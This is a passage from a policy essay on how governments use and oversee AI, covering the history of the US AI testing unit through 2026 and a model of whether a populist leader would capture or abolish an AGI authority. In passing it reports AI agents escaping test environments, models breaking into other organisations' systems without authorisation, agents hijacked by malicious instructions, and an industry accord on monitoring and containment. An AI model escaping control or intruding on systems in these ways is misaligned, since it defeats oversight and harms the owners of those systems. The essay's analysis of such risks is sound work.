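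Police records show where officers found crime, which depends on where they looked, so a program trained on those records to predict crime tends to send officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

Santiago González Bellengeri, the official in charge, played down the unit's novelty, saying in La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich* (2024) that it would use AI to improve procedures already under way. According to Marval's *The Ministry of Security Creates Unit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Security* (2024), the resolution also cited precedents in other countries, including the United States, China, Britain and France.

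Opponents used ordinary legal and political channels. Seven organisations, including Amnesty International's Argentine branch, filed a freedom of information request that August (CELS, *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, 2024). Left-wing deputies introduced a bill to annul the resolution. El Cronista reported that Oscar Agost Carreño, from the moderate opposition, said Congress should debate AI in policing. More than two years later, there is no good public evidence that the unit has predicted a crime.

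Argentina had tried facial recognition before Milei. In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires, under a centre-right mayor few would call a populist, connected it to street cameras to find fugitives. Police held one man, Guillermo Ibarrola, for six days because of a database error that mixed him up with a wanted man of the same name. A court suspended the system in 2022.

### Plans for an AI industry

Milei has tried to attract AI companies by promoting Argentina's cheap energy and cold weather and promising light regulation. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion. Such projects can use a part of the Ley Bases that gives large investors 30 years of stable tax and currency rules. Congress therefore passed a law covering these projects first, which it had not done for the police unit.

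A letter of intent does not require anyone to build anything, and a data centre of that size takes years, so in late 2026 it was too early to judge the plan by its results. But the plan suggests that a libertarian populist who thinks regulation drives companies away might see no reason to found an AGI authority, which would leave none to capture or abolish.

### Reform UK's efficiency teams

Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, won control of ten English councils in May 2025, and he said every county needed a DOGE. The first team went to Kent that June, promising to find waste with AI, data analysis and forensic auditing.

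The imitation lacked DOGE's main asset, a presidential order giving it access to government systems. Reform's team worked for a political party, which has no general right to see a council's contracts or residents' data. County councils also had less to cut, because most of their money goes on social care and other services that the law requires. Kent's cabinet member for efficiency later admitted that he and his colleagues had expected to find waste like that reported in America and had found none.

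*Reform UK’s cost-cutting “DOGE” team shows no intention to visit* (Bisknell, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the team had given no sign that it planned to visit Derbyshire, another Reform council, to help with its budget problems. That November, *Reform’s ‘Doge-style’ crackdown failed to make more savings than other councils* (Barber, 2026) reported research that Reform's councils had saved no more than others. They also declared no savings from ending diversity and climate schemes, although the party had said this could save billions. The article appeared on Left Foot Forward, a site hostile to Reform, but its findings are consistent with what happened in Kent.

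### Britain's Labour government and Estonia

Labour has been at least as keen on AI as Reform. In January 2025 the government accepted an adviser's 50 recommendations for spreading AI through the economy and public services. In August it announced ten more vans with live facial recognition for seven police forces. The cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people.

Parliament had never passed a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers and on data protection and human rights law. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the South Wales force had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. Labour began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025, four months after it announced the vans. The Information Commissioner, who is independent of ministers,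 can audit the police, and people can complain to the Commissioner or go to court.

Estonia has moved more of its government online than almost any other country, and it put AI into schools at about the same time as El Salvador. Its AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils. Estonia's tax authority can issue some decisions with no official involved, because parliament amended the tax law to allow it. Taxpayers can challenge these decisions before the authority and then in court, as they can any other tax decision.

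Estonian officials have also acted without a clear law. In 2025 the public learned that police had been running a network of cameras that recorded number plates. The Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who reviews whether the state acts lawfully, found the legal basis inadequate, and the police switched the cameras off while the government drafted a law to cover them.

### Albania's AI minister

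Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on Albania's public services website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister, with an avatar in traditional dress, and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Opposition deputies shouted and banged their desks until the speaker ended the debate after 25 minutes. The EUISS, the EU's foreign policy institute, reports that 75 percent of Albanians distrust political parties and 60 percent distrust parliament, so a minister with no party had obvious appeal.

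Parliament had already amended the procurement law in 2024 to cover AI, but Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, calls the amendments permissive and unspecific, and they don't settle who is accountable. They provide for a complaints system that uses AI to suspend tenders automatically and to lift the suspensions. Mazelliu, Xhaferaj and Curraj (2025), in *Protecting Human Rights in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that this could weaken the right to a remedy if nobody can step in when the system makes an error. For example, if it wrongly lifted a suspension, the state might sign the contract before a person had read the complaint.

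Albania has no independent authority for AI, and the government's technical standards for AI are only advisory. A data protection law gives individuals the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with serious effects, but most bidders for public contracts are companies, which it does not cover.

Presidential decrees created the post of AI minister, held by Diella, without a separate law. Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts. The court rejected the case in October 2026, so Rama kept his AI minister. It found that the decrees set no general rule it could review, that the deputies had no standing in a dispute between branches of government, and that Diella was not an actual office-holder whose appointment it could examine. According to the ruling, published in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren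 virtuale’ Diella* (2026), Diella has none of a minister's powers, and the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

By then prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella. They accuse its director and deputy director of helping to rig tenders for a criminal group, although Diella's development was not among those tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Nobody had been indicted by August. The Tirana Times reports allegations that suspects used violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. If so, the companies' legal right to appeal did not protect them, and better software would not have either. Still, Albania's special prosecutors were able to investigate the heads of a powerful government agency, which is hard to imagine in El Salvador.

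Diella has done little of the promised work so far. In a speech in autumn 2026, Rama said his government was only now ready to start building the new procurement system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* says people will still make the decisions. Rama also said in the speech that contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the year before the speech. If those figures are right, most of the drop came before the AI.

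Albania is a debatable example of a non-populist government. Rama leads an established socialist party, but BiEPAG (2025), a group of Balkan policy analysts, sees Diella as an extension of his personal, authoritarian style, in which he appoints ministers without consulting anyone.

### Which checks, and how many cases

The table sets one system from each of these countries beside El Salvador's and DOGE's.

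| System | Did the legislature act first? | Can an outside body audit it? | Can people appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, AI in public services | Yes, on the president's proposal | ANIA cannot demand code or an outside audit | On paper, but Bukele's majority replaced the top judges |
| United States, DOGE | No | GAO did, without DOGE's help | In court, often too late |
| Argentina, police AI unit | No | Yes, the national audit office | In court, if they find out |
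| Britain, facial recognition vans | No specific law | Yes, the Information Commissioner | To the commissioner or a court |
| Estonia, automated tax decisions | Yes | Yes, the state auditor and data inspectorate | To the authority, then a court |
| Albania, Diella | Loosely on procurement, not on the post | No dedicated body | Yes, though some bidders were allegedly threatened |

How much AI a government uses does not show whether it is populist. Estonia automates far more than Argentina, and DOGE did much of its damage with ordinary access to databases. Whether parliament legislated first is not much help either, since El Salvador's parliament did while Britain's did not.

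The larger difference is what happens when an outside body objects. Estonia's police responded by switching off their cameras. Trump had dismissed many inspectors general before they could examine DOGE, and Bukele's party had replaced the judges who ruled against him. But Milei, who is also a populist, lost votes in Congress, and some of his decrees were overturned. His case suggests that a government's power to remove a check matters at least as much as its populism, although populism may make it more willing to use that power.

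Governments that are not considered populist can also do great harm, even with all the formal checks in place. From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a self-learning program to help choose which childcare benefit claims to inspect. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and for years the highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rules. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021.

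Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, reached a similar result for surveillance and policing. They followed six AI systems from design to daily use, including Britain's vans, American number-plate readers and a Chinese police platform used in Xinjiang. They expected the features that help authoritarian rule to vary greatly with the type of regime, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. One such feature was human oversight that existed only on paper because staff didn't follow the rules. The study did not examine whether the governments were populist.

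Six governments are too few to settle the matter. Even if exactly three of them had removed a check, and those three were the populist ones, chance alone would produce that split one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three governments from six. The actual record is less clear-cut. The cases are also included because they made news, and they are hard to compare, since the table sets a police unit beside a tax office and EU law binds Estonia but not El Salvador. A better test would follow the same AI systems in one country through a change of government, much as Scheurer and her co-authors did with central banks.

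## The US government's AI testing body, 2023 to 2026

The closest thing the United States has to an AGI authority is a small unit in the Commerce Department that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. Joe Biden's administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it has had two other names since. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. The unit can only test models and publish the results. It has never been able to make a company hand over a model, postpone a release or repair a fault.

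### From "safety" to "standards"

The institute relied on voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, it and its British counterpart had published test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency or include all the leading developers. The government's only compulsory tool came from Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

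Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. The institute survived, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was now to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign models, and protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

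The administration was dismantling USAID in those same months, but it kept CAISI, which was cheap and did a job that Trump's officials wanted done. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, publish what it found. That September, CAISI reported that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

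### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, links the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Earlier in the year the government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

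It was fair to object that Burns would have been testing his former employer's models and those of its competitors. But if a past job at an AI company had been the problem, Paul Christiano would also have had to leave. He once led alignment work at OpenAI and was still CAISI's head of AI safety that summer.

Chris Fall took over from Burns. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser) and Sean Cairncross (the national cyber director), to manage CAISI with him. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), this became widely known only in October, when The Information reported it. CAISI's powers had not changed, but it no longer answered only to the Commerce Department.

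In May the department removed without explanation a section of its website describing CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. The testing continued, so the removal affected only what outsiders could learn about it.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the main role in assessing new models to the Treasury, the Homeland Security agency that defends civilian networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service. They had 60 days to design a scheme. The order never mentions CAISI, and it lists NIST's director only among the officials these agencies must consult.

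Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's cybersecurity capabilities with classified tests, and the NSA's director sets the threshold. If the model meets it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The partners, which the developer and the government choose together, might be companies that run power grids or banks and want to fix their software before attackers get a similar model.

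All of this is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise any licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the aim as making sure "the best and safest tech is deployed rapidly". There was also a practical case for choosing the NSA, which knows far more than NIST about attacks on software and is used to keeping secrets. But the classified tests cover only cyber abilities. The order set up no comparable process for biological weapons or for models that escape their developers' control.

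### The end of public reports

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. One of these models was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had at first given only to a limited group of organisations to look for flaws in their software.

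CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that hostile states might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. CAISI had published the latest of these reports on May 1, less than six weeks before news of the halt. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow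 publication "to the extent possible".

He signed the letter alone. By August, others in Congress were also asking why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

### Deciding about Mythos without CAISI

The administration signed an order that disclaimed any licensing. Within about five weeks, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to suspend access. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it.

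CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and Fall held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome and describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, his former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

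A president could therefore stop a company's model without an AGI authority, by using export law written for other purposes. CAISI had no power to stop a model, which matters for any theory of why the White House wanted control of it.

Fall resigned after a few months, and NIST's director has since run the unit as acting head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the unit's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff. OpenAI's report on GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British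 testers found but none that CAISI found, though secrecy may account for part of that difference.

### "Super intelligence"

In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" got 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order that followed cites no other consultation.

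Trump signed that order, number 14434, on September 29. It required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order left the legal definition of AI and all existing regulations and contracts unchanged. Kratsios had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. NIST had updated its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the afternoon of September 30. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but gained no powers from the change.

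The poll was a small example of technopopulism. Trump asked the people directly, as Correa used to on his Saturday broadcasts, and like Correa he wrote the question. He was less respectful of people who opposed the industry's plans. On August 31 he wrote that communities could only oppose data centres because they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026). In September he alleged a conspiracy against AI. If opponents are backward or part of a conspiracy, a council has no reason to weigh their concerns, such as higher electricity bills, against the new jobs. Müller describes the same habits of mind in populists, but here the populist was defending some of the world's richest companies against local protesters.

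On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed an accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
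- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The government's testers would be an obvious choice for the outside evaluation, but Mascellino mentions no role for them. AP noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

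### The Force and the move to the White House

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon head of research Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. It also includes Vice-President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

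The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, and its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It has no budget and no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Any legal power its members have over AI companies comes from their other jobs. Ferguson, for instance, had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, after AI agents escaped from their test environments. Trump has been free to dismiss him since the Supreme Court's June ruling.

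Clayton may let the AI industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers. The law requires brokers to obey that body's rules and lets the commission reject them. An AI body would have neither that authority nor that oversight unless Congress passed a law.

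Eight days after the announcement, The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Cairncross had helped to stop CAISSI's public reports. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes AI decisions.

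AP reported on November 8 that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. An informal arrangement is harder to examine than a transfer because there may be no order or memorandum to ask for. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had commissioned his council of science advisers to write a report on risks and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership". No later change had become public by early December.

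| | December 2024 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
| Power to compel developers | None | None | None |
| Head | Elizabeth Kelly | Chris Fall | NIST's director, acting |
| Public test reports | On American models | Mainly on Chinese models | None since June |
| Who directs it | Commerce, through NIST | Commerce, with two White House officials | Formally Commerce, informally the White House |

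### Was this political capture?

Burns's removal looks most like capture, because the White House seems to have rejected a qualified official over his connection with a company it was fighting. Some critics of the new arrangement fear that officials could now alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

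The public no longer sees CAISI's reports, so the agency has already been muted, but there is no evidence that anyone has altered a result. A ruler who captures an agency normally uses it, as Orbán's party did with the Media Council's licences. Trump's officials instead mostly worked around CAISI. They gave its most sensitive work to the NSA and decided about Mythos with little regard for its tests. Transformer judged that CAISI "isn't under threat" but had lost influence.

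Industry capture explains some of the record, particularly an accord under which companies police themselves. But it does not explain why the government blocked Anthropic's models or why OpenAI wanted more support for the testers.

The most damaging kind of capture would be hard to detect. Suppose two companies' models did equally badly on a test, and CAISSI warned the rest of the government about one but not the other, whose owner was an ally of the president. Outsiders could notice this if the results were published, but they have had none to compare since June.

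### Or ordinary presidential direction?

CAISI has none of the legal features of an independent agency, although AP calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. Its head has no fixed term and can be fired without cause. Congress has never written its duties into law, though some members have proposed to. Biden's appointees created it and chose its priorities, and Trump's appointees were entitled to choose different ones. Even the White House first became involved because the cabinet secretary in charge invited it.

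Moving closer to the president might also help the unit. Some people told AP it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode supports their view, because CAISI had expertise but little influence on the people making the decisions. There is a precedent in Britain, where the AI institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and AI companies still credit the institute's findings in their own reports.

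Bauer and Becker's test of whether a government has taken options away from its successors also supports this explanation. The next president could appoint a new head and resume publication on the first day, but could not as quickly replace the experts who had left or give the public the warnings it had missed.

The right to direct an agency explains why Trump's officials were allowed to do these things, but it isn't a reason for doing them. They gave security as their reason for halting publication.

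### How far secrecy explains it

A detailed account of how a model broke into a hospital's network could help someone repeat it. This danger was real by 2026, and Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. A government might reasonably want time to decide what was safe to publish.

But secrecy cannot explain what happened before June. Burns would have handled sensitive results anyway, and an attacker could learn nothing useful from a web page listing which companies had agreed to testing. The halt also went further than the danger required. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them, so a report that they are easy to hijack mainly helps people thinking of using them.

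The timing has also become harder to defend. Officials described the halt as a pause while the government carried out Order 14409, and the deadline for the testing scheme was August 1. CAISSI was still publishing nothing 14 weeks after that deadline. The work may have run late, as government work often does. If security is still the reason, the administration could brief congressional committees that handle classified material and publish summaries without the technical details, which is close to what Budd asked for in June. There is no public sign that it has done either.

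## Would a populist government take over an AGI authority or abolish it?

CAISSI had no legal independence. A future Congress might want to protect an AGI authority better, but if the authority licenses AI companies, Congress probably cannot bar the president from firing its leaders without cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that a president may dismiss FTC commissioners for any reason.

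### The end of for-cause protection

*Slaughter* overruled a 1935 case called *Humphrey's Executor*. William Humphrey was an FTC commissioner who called the agency "an instrument of oppression". Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign and, when he refused, dismissed him without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC helped Congress and the courts and used no executive power, so its members did not have to answer to the president.

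Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the 2026 majority opinion, replied that the FTC makes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies, and had recently won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. He classed all of this as executive power, which the constitution gives to the president alone. He argued that anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, and thought officials would not really do so unless the president could dismiss them.

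He also argued on democratic grounds that voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. If Congress shields an agency from the president, the agency tends to follow Congress instead, so independence makes it no freer of politics and does not lead to what he called a "promised land of technocratic governance".

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent for the three justices in the minority. She pointed out that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 ruling to build dozens of agencies, including the commission that regulates nuclear power. She warned that a president could now have such agencies "turned against political enemies" and used to favour allies. The limit of three FTC members per party still stands, but a president can dismiss everyone from the other party and leave their seats empty. By the day of the ruling, the FTC had two members, both Republicans.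 NPR reported that Trump had also dismissed Democrats from agencies that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but was uneasy about the result. Congress had given independent agencies the power to make rules and decide disputes, perhaps because it expected presidents not to control them. Now that presidents do control them, Congress could take those powers back only by passing a law that the president would have good reason to veto, and overriding the veto would require two-thirds of both chambers. Trump praised the decision for "greatly increasing Presidential Power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

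### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the justices treated the central bank differently. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her a proper chance to answer the allegation. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not count as such a chance. Trump may try again if he gives her a hearing, and the courts have not yet decided whether the allegation is true or serious enough to justify dismissal.

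The majority also upheld the governors' for-cause protection, mainly on historical grounds. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and presidents controlled neither. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added the practical argument that doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause turmoil in the world economy.

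An AGI authority would struggle to qualify for this exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might require other agencies to find a comparable institution from the founding era, and there is no obvious one for AI. Sotomayor asked why protection from political interference should stop at monetary policy. Her question is fair, because political control of the most advanced AI could do at least as much harm as political control of interest rates. But the majority relied on the central bank's historical predecessors, not only on the harm interference could do.

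Congress could not easily solve the problem by putting the authority inside the Federal Reserve. In a footnote in *Cook*, the Court says it is not suggesting that Congress could give the bank new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day's *Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked whether even the bank's existing powers are all close enough to monetary policy.

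A body that only tested models would have a better chance than one that licensed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* lists suing in federal court, issuing binding regulations and adjudicating claims among the powers that bring an agency under the new rule. A licensing authority would probably need all three. Roberts left more room for bodies whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature" and which help Congress do its own work, so Congress might be able to protect the head of an office that tested models and reported to it from removal. But if a company refused to hand over a model, someone would have to take it to court, probably the president's Justice Department.

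### A model of the leader's choice

The law affects how easily a leader can capture an agency, but we can't infer from it whether he would want to. A simple model helps separate the two questions. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real agency.

Suppose a leader inherits an independent AGI authority. If he leaves it alone, it will sometimes constrain him, for example by delaying a model that he wants the army to use, and he suffers a loss *c*. If he abolishes it, he suffers a loss *a*, which includes services that he or his voters would miss, such as warnings about unsafe foreign models. If he captures it, he gains the value of its powers, *v*, but suffers a loss *k* from the takeover, which includes lawsuits, bad publicity and the departure of experts who will not work for him.

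His payoffs are therefore −*c* for leaving the authority alone, −*a* for abolishing it and *v* − *k* for capturing it. Capture beats leaving it alone when *v* + *c* > *k*, and beats abolition when *v* + *a* > *k*. If either condition fails, he abolishes the authority when *a* < *c* and otherwise leaves it alone.

| Invented case | c | a | v | k | Leave alone | Abolish | Capture | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
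| Licensing authority with strong protection | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | −3 | −4 | −4 | Leave alone |
| The same authority with weak protection | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −3 | −4 | 4 | Capture |
| Testing body that few people would miss | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −3 | −1 | −1.5 | Abolish |

The two licensing authorities differ only in *k*, which *Slaughter* reduced for American agencies. Before the ruling, a president who wanted to control a commission had to wait for terms to expire or risk losing in court. Now he can dismiss the commissioners and has only the political consequences to consider.

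Giving the authority fewer powers, so that it is less worth taking, may not be enough to prevent capture. Suppose the weakly protected authority loses every power the leader could use, so that *v* falls from 6 to 0. Capture now gives him −2, which is still better than −3 or −4. He would take the authority over just to silence it, and since *v* cannot fall below zero, further cuts to its powers would not change his mind. In practice, removing an agency's powers also makes it less of a nuisance. If *c* fell to 1, he would leave the authority alone, but it would then do little to protect the public.

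Strong legal protection alone can also fail. If few people would miss the well-protected authority, so that *a* is 1 instead of 4, the leader abolishes it. Independence did not save the Second Bank of the United States, which is the Court's best historical argument for an independent central bank. President Andrew Jackson, whom many historians call a populist, attacked the Bank as a tool of the rich. Private shareholders chose most of its directors, so he could not fill it with his own people. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter. He then had the government's deposits moved to state banks that his officials selected, and dismissed a Treasury secretary who refused to move them.

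### Why capture is a reasonable forecast

Those who expect capture assume that an AGI authority strong enough to license companies or run the most advanced systems would be so valuable to control (a very high *v*) that little would deter an ambitious leader from taking it over.

The Federal Reserve is the closest American comparison, since it is an expert body with powers that presidents want. Trump tried to change its membership and made no serious attempt to close it. He tried to dismiss Cook, and he threatened to dismiss Jerome Powell if Powell did not leave the board when his term as chairman ended in May 2026. Powell stayed on as a governor under the new chairman, Kevin Warsh. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump's critics think he really wanted control over interest rates. His administration says that Cook's dismissal was about her mortgages. In other countries too, the studies of central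 banks found that modern populists pressured the banks but hardly ever tried to do without them.

Cook's case also suggests that legal protection is weaker than it appears if a president can find a plausible charge. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that "cause" at the Federal Reserve must imply that a governor is unfit for the job, and cannot just be a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Courts will have to decide whether a charge shows unfitness or is a pretext, perhaps years after the president acts. An AI expert may be easier to accuse than an economist, because many AI experts have worked for AI companies or hold shares in them.

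### Agencies that do close

Populist governments have abolished many agencies. Mexico closed seven in one amendment, and DOGE closed USAID within months. A populist who disliked an AGI authority could abolish it too, especially if he thought, like Milei, that regulation mostly drives companies away.

These cases are weaker evidence against the capture forecast than they appear. In the model's terms, Mexico's government gained most of *v* without taking over the agencies, because its ministries received most of their powers. If a populist president closed a licensing authority, the effect would depend mainly on who issued the licences afterwards. He might not need licensing powers at all, since Trump used export controls to stop Anthropic's models.

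USAID, most of whose work ended, is a better precedent for a body that only tests and warns. Such a body would have few defenders unless its warnings had visibly prevented a disaster. A populist government would be at least as likely to abolish it as to take it over, and a leader may do neither if he can tell it to stop publishing.

### Populists who oppose AI

Many populists would rather stop AI than control it. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. But people vote against data centres for many reasons, including electricity bills and water use, and some of these voters probably use AI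 every day.

Some politicians on the left are similarly opposed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the building of new datacenters until Congress passes new safeguards (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). In September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose this.

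Müller does not count Bernie Sanders as a populist, but a populist could easily borrow the language of *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the senator's office. In it, Sanders says that the people, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", must decide humanity's future. Yet his bill would also create a powerful federal agency advised by a board of AI experts, so opposing AI doesn't have to mean opposing an AGI authority. A populist who had promised to restrain the AI companies would need officials to do it, and would have good reason to keep the authority and appoint people who shared his view.

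A populist leader who used the authority's power to refuse AI models would have captured it if he refused only the models of companies that had financed his opponents. Refusing every dangerous model would be a policy, and voters might have chosen it. Hostility to AI makes abolition more likely mainly where the authority runs AI systems itself, because a leader who had promised to stop such systems might shut down the authority along with them.

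### Capture by the AI companies

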